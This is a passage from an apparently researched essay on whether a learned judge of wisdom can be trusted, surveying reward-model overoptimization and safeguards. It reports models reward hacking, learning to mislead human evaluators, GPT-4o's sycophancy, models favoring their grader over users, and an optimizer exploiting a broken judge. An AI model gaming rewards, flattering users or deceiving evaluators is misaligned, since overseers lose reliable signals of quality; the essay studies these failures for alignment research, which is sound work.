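| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

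The models' correctness barely changed, but their mistakes became harder to spot. The reading model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong. With the first reward model, people's error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

The evaluators had only three minutes to judge answers about a passage of several thousand words, and ten minutes to judge a program. More time would surely have helped them. But the reward model for the reading task was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, and the evaluators' error rate rose more with that reward model than with the general one. So training on careful judgments doesn't guarantee that the resulting system's answers will be easy to judge.

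Developers can test most of a wiser-than judge's unrated verdicts by asking people to vote on the same pairs. This important check is weaker if training has made unwise cards more persuasive, because the voters may make the same mistake as the judge. Nobody would notice, since there are no known correct answers to compare the votes against.

A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had at first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, an explanation it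 repeated in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user tests, released the update on April 25, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

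Sycophancy would be an especially hard artifact for a wiser-than judge to detect because it resembles some real values. A card about taking a person's feelings seriously could be wise "when advising someone in distress". Heavy optimization might produce a slightly different card, under which the chatbot agrees with whatever the person feels. Voters who read a warm story about the change could easily approve of it.

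In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward that was partly about wisdom. OpenAI used the reward to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for a "playful and wise AI mentor". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

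The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy instructions, but goblin mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without them. OpenAI suspects that later training on the model's own answers also spread the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

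The reward was meant to encourage playfulness as well as wisdom, and goblins were probably rewarded for playfulness. Still, the case is relevant to a judge whose verdicts are supposed to depend on context, because a phrase that earns a reward "when advising someone in distress" could spread to conversations about homework. It would also be harder to notice than a goblin, because if values cards gradually filled up with words like "presence" and "unfolding", many readers would just think the cards were about wisdom.

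### Models that side with their grader

The models could develop the goblin habit by trial and error, without being told about the reward. A more capable system might also work out what its judge likes and deliberately write for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

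Graders and users usually favor similar answers, so a good answer doesn't show which of them the model is trying to satisfy. The researchers therefore took versions of the model from different points in training and taught each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

This matters for unrated comparisons because such a system could look for artifacts it had never produced before. For example, it might infer that a judge trained on GPT-4's stories favors cards about personal growth, and present every value as a form of growth. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. The researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, and the training run included no safety training.

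### Which flaw a system exploits first

Without this kind of planning, a system has to produce an artifact by chance before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this fact to predict which of a judge's flaws a system will exploit first. They multiply two quantities that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = p × FPR

Here p is the share of the system's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

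Suppose a system writes 256 values cards per step. Vague spiritual language dominates 5% of them, and the judge wrongly approves 40% of those, giving 256 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 5.1 undeserved rewards per step. The judge wrongly approves 95% of cards with invented quotations from sages, but only 0.1% of cards contain them, giving 0.24 undeserved rewards per step. The formula predicts that the system will exploit vague language first, even though the judge's error rate is higher on invented quotations.

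Lyu and colleagues tested the formula by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge, a language model that compared the model's answers with the correct ones. Before this training, they taught the model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates, so that the most frequent kinds were not always the ones that fooled the judge most often.

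The small model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Exploitation also began earlier when exposure was higher. In six further runs, the researchers taught the model two kinds of worthless answer, and exposure correctly predicted which would take over first in all six.

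Accuracy was again a poor guide to how easily a judge could be exploited. On difficult problems, the small model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in one run. The more accurate judge accepted one of the worthless answers on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Worthless answers were reassuringly rare before the researchers added more. They made up only 19 of 174,760 answers, and the model exploited nothing when the researchers left them that rare. A system that writes values cards may not have this protection, because vague, elevated language is probably far more common in model-written text about values than worthless answers are in mathematics.

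Exploitation also occurred only on difficult problems. The training method generates eight answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A worthless answer that fools the judge therefore has a large effect on training when the model can rarely solve the problem.

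These numbers don't apply to a wiser-than judge, because it would give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting a card. The same training method could still magnify the judge's errors in an unfamiliar context. If all eight cards were about equally wise, most of the differences between their scores would come from those errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation would make them larger.

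The formula predicts only the first flaw, because exposure changes during training. In some runs, the model later switched to a flaw that fooled the judge more often. When the researchers automatically rejected one kind of worthless answer in four runs, the model exploited a different flaw each time. Likewise, banning phrases that sound profound might just lead a model to exploit another flaw in a wiser-than judge.

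The flaw can also be in the software around the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to experts' ratings. The system once replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's original ratings, which included many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder. The paper is one engineer's field report, but it illustrates how a search for better scores can keep a change that no person would have chosen.

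### Evidence for real gains

The strongest example on the other side is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combined these predictions to pick a statement. Participants criticized it, and the system produced a revised version in the same way.

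People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated its statements higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. The learned judge was therefore useful on texts nobody had rated, for people whose preferences it had to infer from about a paragraph of writing. A wiser-than judge would have to do something similar with a new value.

The high ratings for clarity and informativeness count against the possible objection that the statements won endorsement by being vague enough for everyone to read their own view into them. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements incorporated criticism from minorities instead of simply repeating the majority's view.

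But the system selected statements by predicted endorsement, and the main result measured endorsement. It shows that the predictions were good enough to be useful, but leaves open whether the statements were wise. Participants also knew their own opinions, so they could tell whether a statement represented them. A voter who has never lived by a value has less basis for judging whether it is wiser than another.

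The second example is about moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These ratings are evidence of quality if readers can recognize good moral advice, and often they can. For example, a reader may notice that an answer overlooks the sister's side of a family quarrel. Readers of an advice column can also see the whole problem in a few paragraphs, unlike the evaluators who had three minutes for a long passage. But they never find out what happened to the person who asked. They also don't have to live with the advice, so they lose nothing by approving an answer that sounds balanced but is useless to someone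 who has to decide soon.

Presentation affects ratings. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that both people and AI models judged identical texts differently depending on whether the texts were attributed to a human. Researchers can hide the author, but an answer's tone and fluency remain visible. Rewriting both sets of advice in the same plain style and asking people to rate them again would provide stronger evidence. If GPT-4o kept its lead, its advantage would probably come from the advice itself.

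We can't distinguish real gains from artifacts by high approval alone, because Wen and colleagues' models also won more approval. The difference was visible in that study because it measured correctness separately. For wisdom, the closest equivalent might be to ask people who have lived by the new value for some time whether they still think it replaced the old one.

### How much optimization each result involved

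The favorable results come from mild optimization, or from none aimed at the rating in question. The Habermas Machine mainly chose among drafts. Even with 100 drafts, best-of-n selection would apply only 3.6 nats of optimization pressure, though this figure excludes the pressure from earlier training that adapted the language model to the task. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o for advice without selecting answers by how highly people would rate them. GPT-4o's earlier training did reward answers that users liked, but that pressure is less direct than training on ratings of moral advice.

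The clearest failures came from models trained with reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues' model produced 76,800 answers in a run, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o and the Nerdy personality. This pattern fits the rise and fall of quality in the experiments with gold models, but the studies used different models, tasks and measures of success, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

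GPT-4o appears in the evidence for both answers. Dillion and colleagues published their results before the sycophantic update, so their raters judged an earlier version. Within months, OpenAI had given users' approval a more direct role in training, and the new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it. Users who tried that version before its release had seemed to like it.

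## Which safeguards limit overoptimization, and what do they cost?

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons why a moral graph should be less prone to overoptimization than an ordinary reward model. Each value applies only in its own context, so training is less likely to push any one value too far. Values cards also come closer than goals or preferences to "what we really care about", which should leave less of a mismatch for a system to exploit. Both arguments have some merit, but a developer would still need the safeguards developed for reward models. Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards on a judge of wisdom, so the evidence for them comes from work on chatbot answers, summaries and questions with checkable answers.

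### What contexts and values cards can prevent

Tying a value to a context limits where it applies, so curiosity should give way to another value when a user begins to panic. This protects against a system that applies one value in every situation.

Comparing values separately for each context doesn't limit how hard a system optimizes within a context, as Klingefjord and colleagues concede. A system could write thousands of values cards for "when advising someone in distress" and keep the one the judge overrates most. A learned judge also uses the same network in every context, so a phrase it overrates in one context will probably score too high in others.

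Using contexts also creates a weakness, because a chatbot that steers the conversation can influence which standard applies to it. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, the software generates context phrases from the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own messages, and matches them to contexts in the graph. If the chatbot can choose among 100 answers and steer toward any of ten contexts, it has 1,000 chances of a high score instead of 100. Developers could work out the context from the user's words alone, but the chatbot could still influence it because those words are partly replies to the chatbot.

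The argument about closeness concerns only part of the error. People's votes can differ from what is wise, and the judge's scores can differ from people's votes. Better values cards might reduce the error in the votes, but the judge would still make errors in predicting them. Suppose wisdom and both errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. By the rule from Gao and colleagues, a third of any gain in score is then real. If values cards cut the variance of the voting error by three quarters, the real share rises to 44%, which would be a useful improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues have not measured how much closer the cards come.

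### Limits on how far a system may move

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting system. The reward for a text x becomes

reward = judge's score − β × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original systems write x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained system writes a card 100 times as often as the original did, the penalty is 0.05 points with β = 0.01 and 0.92 points with β = 0.2.

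In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on preferences from a larger gold model, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and then trained a chatbot against them. With a single reward model, only a KL penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated overoptimization, and it significantly lowered the chatbot's final quality. The penalty takes little extra computation, but it limits real improvements as well as false ones.

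Keeping a system close to its starting point can also fail as a safeguard if it starts far from the examples people rated. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that those examples usually come from a different system than the one in training. In the moral graph trial, participants developed the cards in interviews with GPT-4. Another system might start out writing quite different cards, and staying near that start wouldn't keep it near the cards people voted on.

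A developer could instead stop training early or limit the number of candidates in best-of-n. Both take few resources, but the judge's score keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Finding the peak would take human votes on cards from several stages of training.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference model during training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own new answers. This finding challenges the usual assumption that a more conservative start is safer.

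### Taking a low estimate from several judges

Another approach is to train several judges and distrust a high score that only some of them give. In this example, five judges scored two cards.

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 2.5 from every judge |
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

The mean favors card A because one judge likes it very much. The two cautious rules favor card B. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

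cautious score = −t × log(average of exp(−score / t))

A very large t gives the mean and a very small t gives the lowest score. With t = 1, card A scores 2.2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean approximates the formula at t = 1, but it can be much harsher, and here it gives card A a score of 1.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization. Their final quality was about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Simply averaging the five scores led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty (β = 0.01), which caused no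 notable loss of quality.

This safeguard requires training and running five judges instead of one. Coste and colleagues consider this fairly inexpensive, because all five start from the same pretrained language model. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that sharing a pretrained model is also a weakness. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, others from the same pretrained model overrated its choice, while those from different pretrained models scored it significantly lower.

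Ensembles of judges with different pretraining worked better than single judges or ensembles with shared pretraining. In best-of-n on summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original system 90% of the time when the ensemble's judges had different pretraining, 87.3% when they shared it, and 85.3% with a single judge. But pretraining five language models is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs in which several small scoring parts share one network, but those parts also share whatever the network learned in pretraining.

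Even in the more diverse ensembles, every judge rewarded some of the same unwanted patterns, so using a low estimate of the reward offered no protection against them. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and lost their numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy.

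Taking the lowest score also requires the judges to use the same scale. Under Bradley-Terry training, a judge that adds ten points to every card in a context fits the votes just as well, but its score would almost never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by pulling the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

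Judges that learn from the same votes can make the same mistakes. If the wiser card in nearly every rated pair is also the more abstract one, five judges may all learn to reward abstract wording. Judges that share a base model can also share its biases, such as Llama's toward agency. When five such judges agree about a pair nobody has rated, they may agree only because they learned the same shortcut.

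Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal this. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance s and an individual part with variance u. For J judges,

variance of the average error = s + u/J

average disagreement = u × (J − 1)/J

If five judges each have an independent error with variance u = 0.5 and share an error with variance s, their disagreement is 0.4 whatever s is. The error of their average score has a variance of 0.1 if s = 0, but 0.6 if s = 0.5. Adding judges never brings that variance below s. A developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human votes, to tell these cases apart.

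Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors)

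The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Human panels in Kohli's three datasets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

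These questions have clearer answers than most questions about wisdom, but similar correlations appear elsewhere. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling online products, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

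The evidence on cautious rules is mixed for a similar reason. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the plain mean usually matched or nearly matched the cautious rules. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to mathematics questions, and none was clearly better than the mean. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points. Cautious rules probably did better in Coste and colleagues' experiments because random wrong labels affect each judge differently, and disagreement can reveal such errors. A wiser-than judge would also have errors from GPT-4's stories, which every judge trained on those votes would tend to share.

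### Penalizing unfamiliar cards

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gets a low estimate without an ensemble by considering the worst case among all judges that fit the votes about equally well. In the earlier example of a plain, wise card and an abstract, less wise one, the compatible judges gave the plain card leads from −2 to 2, so the worst case doesn't favor either card. An ensemble that had learned to reward abstract wording would have confidently chosen the less wise card. The worst-case method works only if the network represents wisdom and abstractness separately, and the paper's theory assumes that a judge's score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

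*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes unfamiliar answers. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers, then subtracts the size of the prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers, from the score. The table shows the share of correct choices at the best number of candidates and at 512 candidates. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics questions.

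| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty takes about as much computing as scoring the answer a second time, and the second network needs no human labels. An earlier method keeps the selected answers, taken as a whole, close to what the original system would write. Yu and colleagues argue that this is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them.

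On the two harder sets, picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This is a reason for caution in applying the method to wisdom, because an ordinary answer to a mathematics question has a fair chance of being right, but a value that improves on everything in the moral graph is likely to look unusual. A strong penalty could keep a wiser-than judge from choosing nonsense, but it would do so by making the judge favor conventional advice.

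### New votes on what the system writes

All these methods work with votes that people have already cast. A developer can also ask people to vote on the cards that the optimized system produces, retrain the judge on the new votes, and repeat. This addresses the cause of the problem, because optimization tends to produce pairs missing from the original data.

In the example of the plain card and the abstract card, each vote for the plain card adds 2.13 to the loss of a judge that responds only to abstract wording, but only 0.13 to the loss of one that responds to wisdom. Nobody knows how many rounds of correction a wiser-than judge would need, since training against each corrected judge may expose a new flaw.

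The choice of pairs matters because votes are expensive. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which asking people about the pairs on which several judges disagreed most worked no better than choosing pairs at random. Choosing pairs by disagreement would miss errors that the judges share. A developer could add random pairs and the highest-scoring cards, even where all the judges agree.

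Voters can also change. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a fixed judge gets worse when applied to people whose preferences differ from those in its training data, and that retraining it is slow and costly. They propose a model that reads a few of the new group's votes along with the pair to be judged. For a simplified version, they prove that yes-or-no votes can leave an error that remains no matter how many examples the model gets. In their theory, adding response times solves this problem, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Response times would be less informative for the moral graph, where a vote might be slow only because the story took longer to read.

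New votes can't correct errors that the voters share with the judge. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write wrong answers that people approved of. If a system similarly learns to write unwise cards that voters approve of, retraining the judge on those votes will make it more confident in the same mistake.

### Leaving comparisons undecided

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. The moral graph already has gaps where conflicts remained unresolved, and Klingefjord and colleagues let the model use its discretion there.

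In Kohli's results, the majority of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 questions. A panel that abstained unless all nine agreed would be right on 90.9% of the questions it answered, but it would leave 681 undecided. It would still give 29 wrong answers, and a system trained against the panel could learn to produce more cases where all nine agree on a wrong answer.

Many comparisons could be close enough to justify abstaining. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on people's choices between chatbot answers. None scored as high as 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding measures such as length and toxicity raised the best score to 0.84. But giving a wiser-than judge the length of each card might teach it to favor longer cards.

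A developer has to decide how much reward to give when the judge abstains. With an average reward, a system with a poor card can benefit from making the card too obscure to judge, but if the reward is very low, the system will avoid unfamiliar values altogether. The developer could avoid this choice by sending undecided pairs to people, but each pair would then need its own votes.

More votes can help when the judge is uncertain because it lacks information. But if people understand both values and find neither wiser, as with curiosity and a healthy family environment, the values are incomparable, and more votes should confirm that.

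### Detecting unstable preferences inside the judge

The methods so far rely mainly on scores and votes, but the judge's internal state can also reveal a problem. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows how rewording and stock phrases can reverse a reward model's preferences, and describes a way to detect those reversals. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the reward model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier then learns which features distinguish altered pairs from normal ones.

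For a reward model built on Llama, the classifier recognized reworded pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data with 94.6% accuracy. A classifier that used the raw internal state was 50.9% accurate, little better than guessing. On questions about factual truth, accuracy with the sparse features ranged from 78.6% to 95.6% across four reward models.

Repairing the preferences was harder. Of two methods, the one that worked better overall used the same features to learn a correction to the score. On the harmlessness data, it corrected the Llama-based model's preference in 81.3% of pairs with stock phrases but only 20.5% of reworded pairs. It also reversed 4% to 6% of the preferences that were already right. The reward model needs no retraining, but the developer has to train an autoencoder for it and collect examples of altered pairs.

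The researchers leave the use that matters most here, monitoring during reinforcement learning, to future work. They trained their classifier on rewordings that GPT-4o made on purpose, and a system in training might find other kinds of artifacts. Adding the classifier's verdict to the reward would give the system one more judge to exploit. It would be safer to use the classifier as an alarm that stops training and calls for human votes.

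### Using the judge only to propose comparisons

A more cautious plan uses the judge to search unrated pairs for likely gains in wisdom. People vote on its suggestions, and only the edges they accept enter the moral graph. No system is ever optimized against the judge's verdicts on unrated pairs. Klingefjord and colleagues hope for something similar from a future superintelligent system.

If the judge proposes 20 edges and each gets 15 votes, that takes 300 votes, or three from each of 100 participants. At 15 minutes each, the median for the same process in the trial, they will spend about 25 hours in total. Even if the voters accept all 20 edges, those edges cover less than 0.6% of the 3,570 pairs in a single context.

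Mistakes will be common among the judge's proposals. Choosing the top 20 of 3,570 pairs applies about 5.2 nats of optimization pressure, roughly the same as best-of-500. But the selection happens only once, and a mistake that the voters catch uses up 15 votes without changing any system's behavior. Suppose six of the 20 proposals are wrong, an edge needs at least eight of 15 votes, and people vote independently.

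| Chance that a voter approves a wrong edge | Chance that the edge is accepted | Wrong edges accepted, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 21% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 79% | 4.7 |

Voting filters out mistakes well if most voters notice them. If a good story persuades 60% of voters that a mistake is wise, most such mistakes get through, and adding votes lets even more through. The plan therefore depends on whether people can recognize a value that is wiser than their own.

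Optimizing directly against the judge is much faster than waiting for human votes. Lyu and colleagues' model produced 76,800 answers in one run, and collecting 15 votes on each would take 1,152,000 votes. A developer who uses the judge only for proposals can grow the graph only as fast as people can vote.

This plan still needs a learned judge. After people choose a value, a reward model has to score how well each answer fits it, and training can overoptimize that score too. These errors should be easier to find, because a person can check an answer against the card's list of things to attend to.

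## Can the judge recognize values wiser than those of its raters?

People can reliably check whether a judge's proposed values are wiser only if they can recognize a gain in wisdom that they would not have reached themselves. Everyday life suggests they often can. Someone who always changes the subject when a friend is grieving may never think to ask about the person who died, but may see at once that asking is better when they hear another friend do it.

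Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people could use this ability to check edges added by a superintelligent system. Where people can't check an edge, a weaker AI system might be able to, and people would check that system. A wiser-than judge trained on the accepted edges could eventually favor values that none of its original raters held.

### What people recognized in one another's values

In the moral graph trial, according to the paper's main text, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position between its neighbors. Klingefjord and colleagues infer that people can endorse values wiser than their own, and so that people or weaker systems can evaluate a stronger system's moral reasoning. But an appendix describes the result differently, saying that participants with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases. Only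 the appendix's version would show that people recognized a wiser value, because participants could consider the position fair and still think their own value was wiser. The main text describes the survey question in more detail and is probably closer to what participants saw.

The difference matters for participants with firm convictions. One began by writing that abortion is murder, and the interview led to a card called "Religious Adherence", which the participant accepted only for conversations with fellow Christians. The winning card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", directs attention to a person's conscience and their own relationship with their faith. Someone who believes that scripture settles the matter could accept that other voters ranked this card higher without agreeing that it makes obedience unnecessary. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report what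 this participant thought of the winning card.

The "Informed Autonomy" card is better evidence. The researchers used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Of the 20 different values in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, appearing in 22% of them, or about 13. The card rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in. Nobody had decided in advance whose experience should count for more, so voters without this experience seem to have recognized wisdom in the card.

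This is one card on one question, though, and the researchers don't compare its rise with that of cards common among other participants. The card also fell slightly when they ranked cards by direct votes, so its rise depended on how PageRank passes support along the graph. GPT-4's stories may also have helped the card rise. Russo and colleagues found that autonomy made up about four times as large a share of the values in language models' moral explanations as in people's, and GPT-4 may be especially good at writing stories in which someone learns to respect autonomy.

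In the follow-up survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Together with "Informed Autonomy", these results make it plausible that people can learn from their peers in this way.

### Why a superhuman proposer is different

Every card in the trial was based on a participant's experience, because the chatbot asked participants about choices they had made. Voters who approved of "Informed Autonomy" were judging a value that other people had drawn from experience. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people learn what a value involves paying attention to only by living by it regularly. An AI system could propose a value that nobody has ever lived by, and then no one could report how it had turned out.

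The participants also weren't competing for approval. They wrote their cards in a session that typically took 15 minutes, whereas an AI system could try millions of wordings and stories and keep those that voters like best. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that such training can make mistakes more persuasive.

A developer who saw only the approval rate could mistake greater persuasiveness for progress. Suppose half of all proposed edges are real gains in wisdom, and voters approve 90% of the real gains and 20% of the false ones. They approve 55% of all proposed edges, and 82% of the approved edges are real gains. If a more persuasive system gets voters to approve 80% of the false gains, and they still approve 90% of the real ones, the approval rate rises to 85%, but only 53% of the approved edges are real gains.

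Klingefjord and colleagues list "only human values" among the limitations of their method, because it can't go beyond the moral progress people have made. Some AI systems are already in situations no person has faced. Instagram's recommender, for example, influences what billions of people pay attention to. No participant has chosen what billions of people will see, so an interviewer can't ask what they attended to in making that choice.

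Even when people have relevant experience, it may also mislead them. Participants describe what they would attend to, but an AI system will act on the answer. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that an AI system's ideal role in therapy may differ from a human therapist's. For instance, a therapist's sense of when to share something from their own life is of little use to a chatbot.

### Predicting raters or tracking wisdom

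Even with excellent raters, a judge might learn what raters would say instead of what is wiser. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes this kind of problem using an imaginary vault with a diamond inside. An AI system runs the defenses and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened.

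One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts into words what the network has inferred about the vault. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in training. But if a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could notice, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

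A wiser-than judge could compare how wise two values are, or it could predict which one voters would choose. Where voters choose the wiser value, both judges give the same answer, so the votes can't distinguish them. Training favors the judge that predicts voters on pairs where most voters are wrong. Suppose 80% of voters choose the less wise value in a pair. A judge that assigns that value a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50 per vote, while a judge that assigns 80% to the wiser value has an average loss of 1.33.

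Removing the voters' mistakes from the data would take away this advantage but only leave the judges tied. A developer would also need to know which votes were mistaken, which is hardest for the values on which the judges differ most.

Training might still produce the better judge. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would become a direct translator, because the network already has a model of the situation and translating from that model may be the most natural way to answer. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case. Their argument therefore shows that a judge could go wrong, but not how often.

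Rewarding the right kind of judge is also difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to what the network has computed. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that information as a random seed to choose among the beliefs a person might hold. A judge of values could likewise change its verdict whenever the network predicted different consequences, without its verdicts improving.

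The vault example is also easier than wisdom in that there is a plain fact about whether the diamond is on its pedestal. Christiano and colleagues chose such questions partly because they aren't "philosophically fraught". It is less obvious that there is always a fact about which of two values is wiser.

### Where meanings of "wise" come apart

People can agree on how a word applies in every familiar case and still mean different things by it. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) gives the example of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. A child may learn the word by hearing that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and a prisoner in constant pain is not. All three measures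 fit both cases, so nobody will notice which one she has learned until she has to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

A judge that learns "wise" from familiar cases is in the same position as the child. This wouldn't matter much if the possible meanings were merely imperfectly correlated. Two normally distributed qualities with a correlation of 0.9 rank 86% of random pairs the same way. The card that scores highest on one quality out of 1,000 is, on average, 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on that quality and 2.9 above it on the other. Even strong selection for the wrong meaning would therefore produce a card that was excellent by the right one.

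Alexander suspects that morality is worse than this. He compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. Stealing from the poor is wrong under utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities, but each one, taken far enough, leads to conclusions that followers of the others find appalling. Measuring how well the theories agree on cases like theft would not reveal this divergence.

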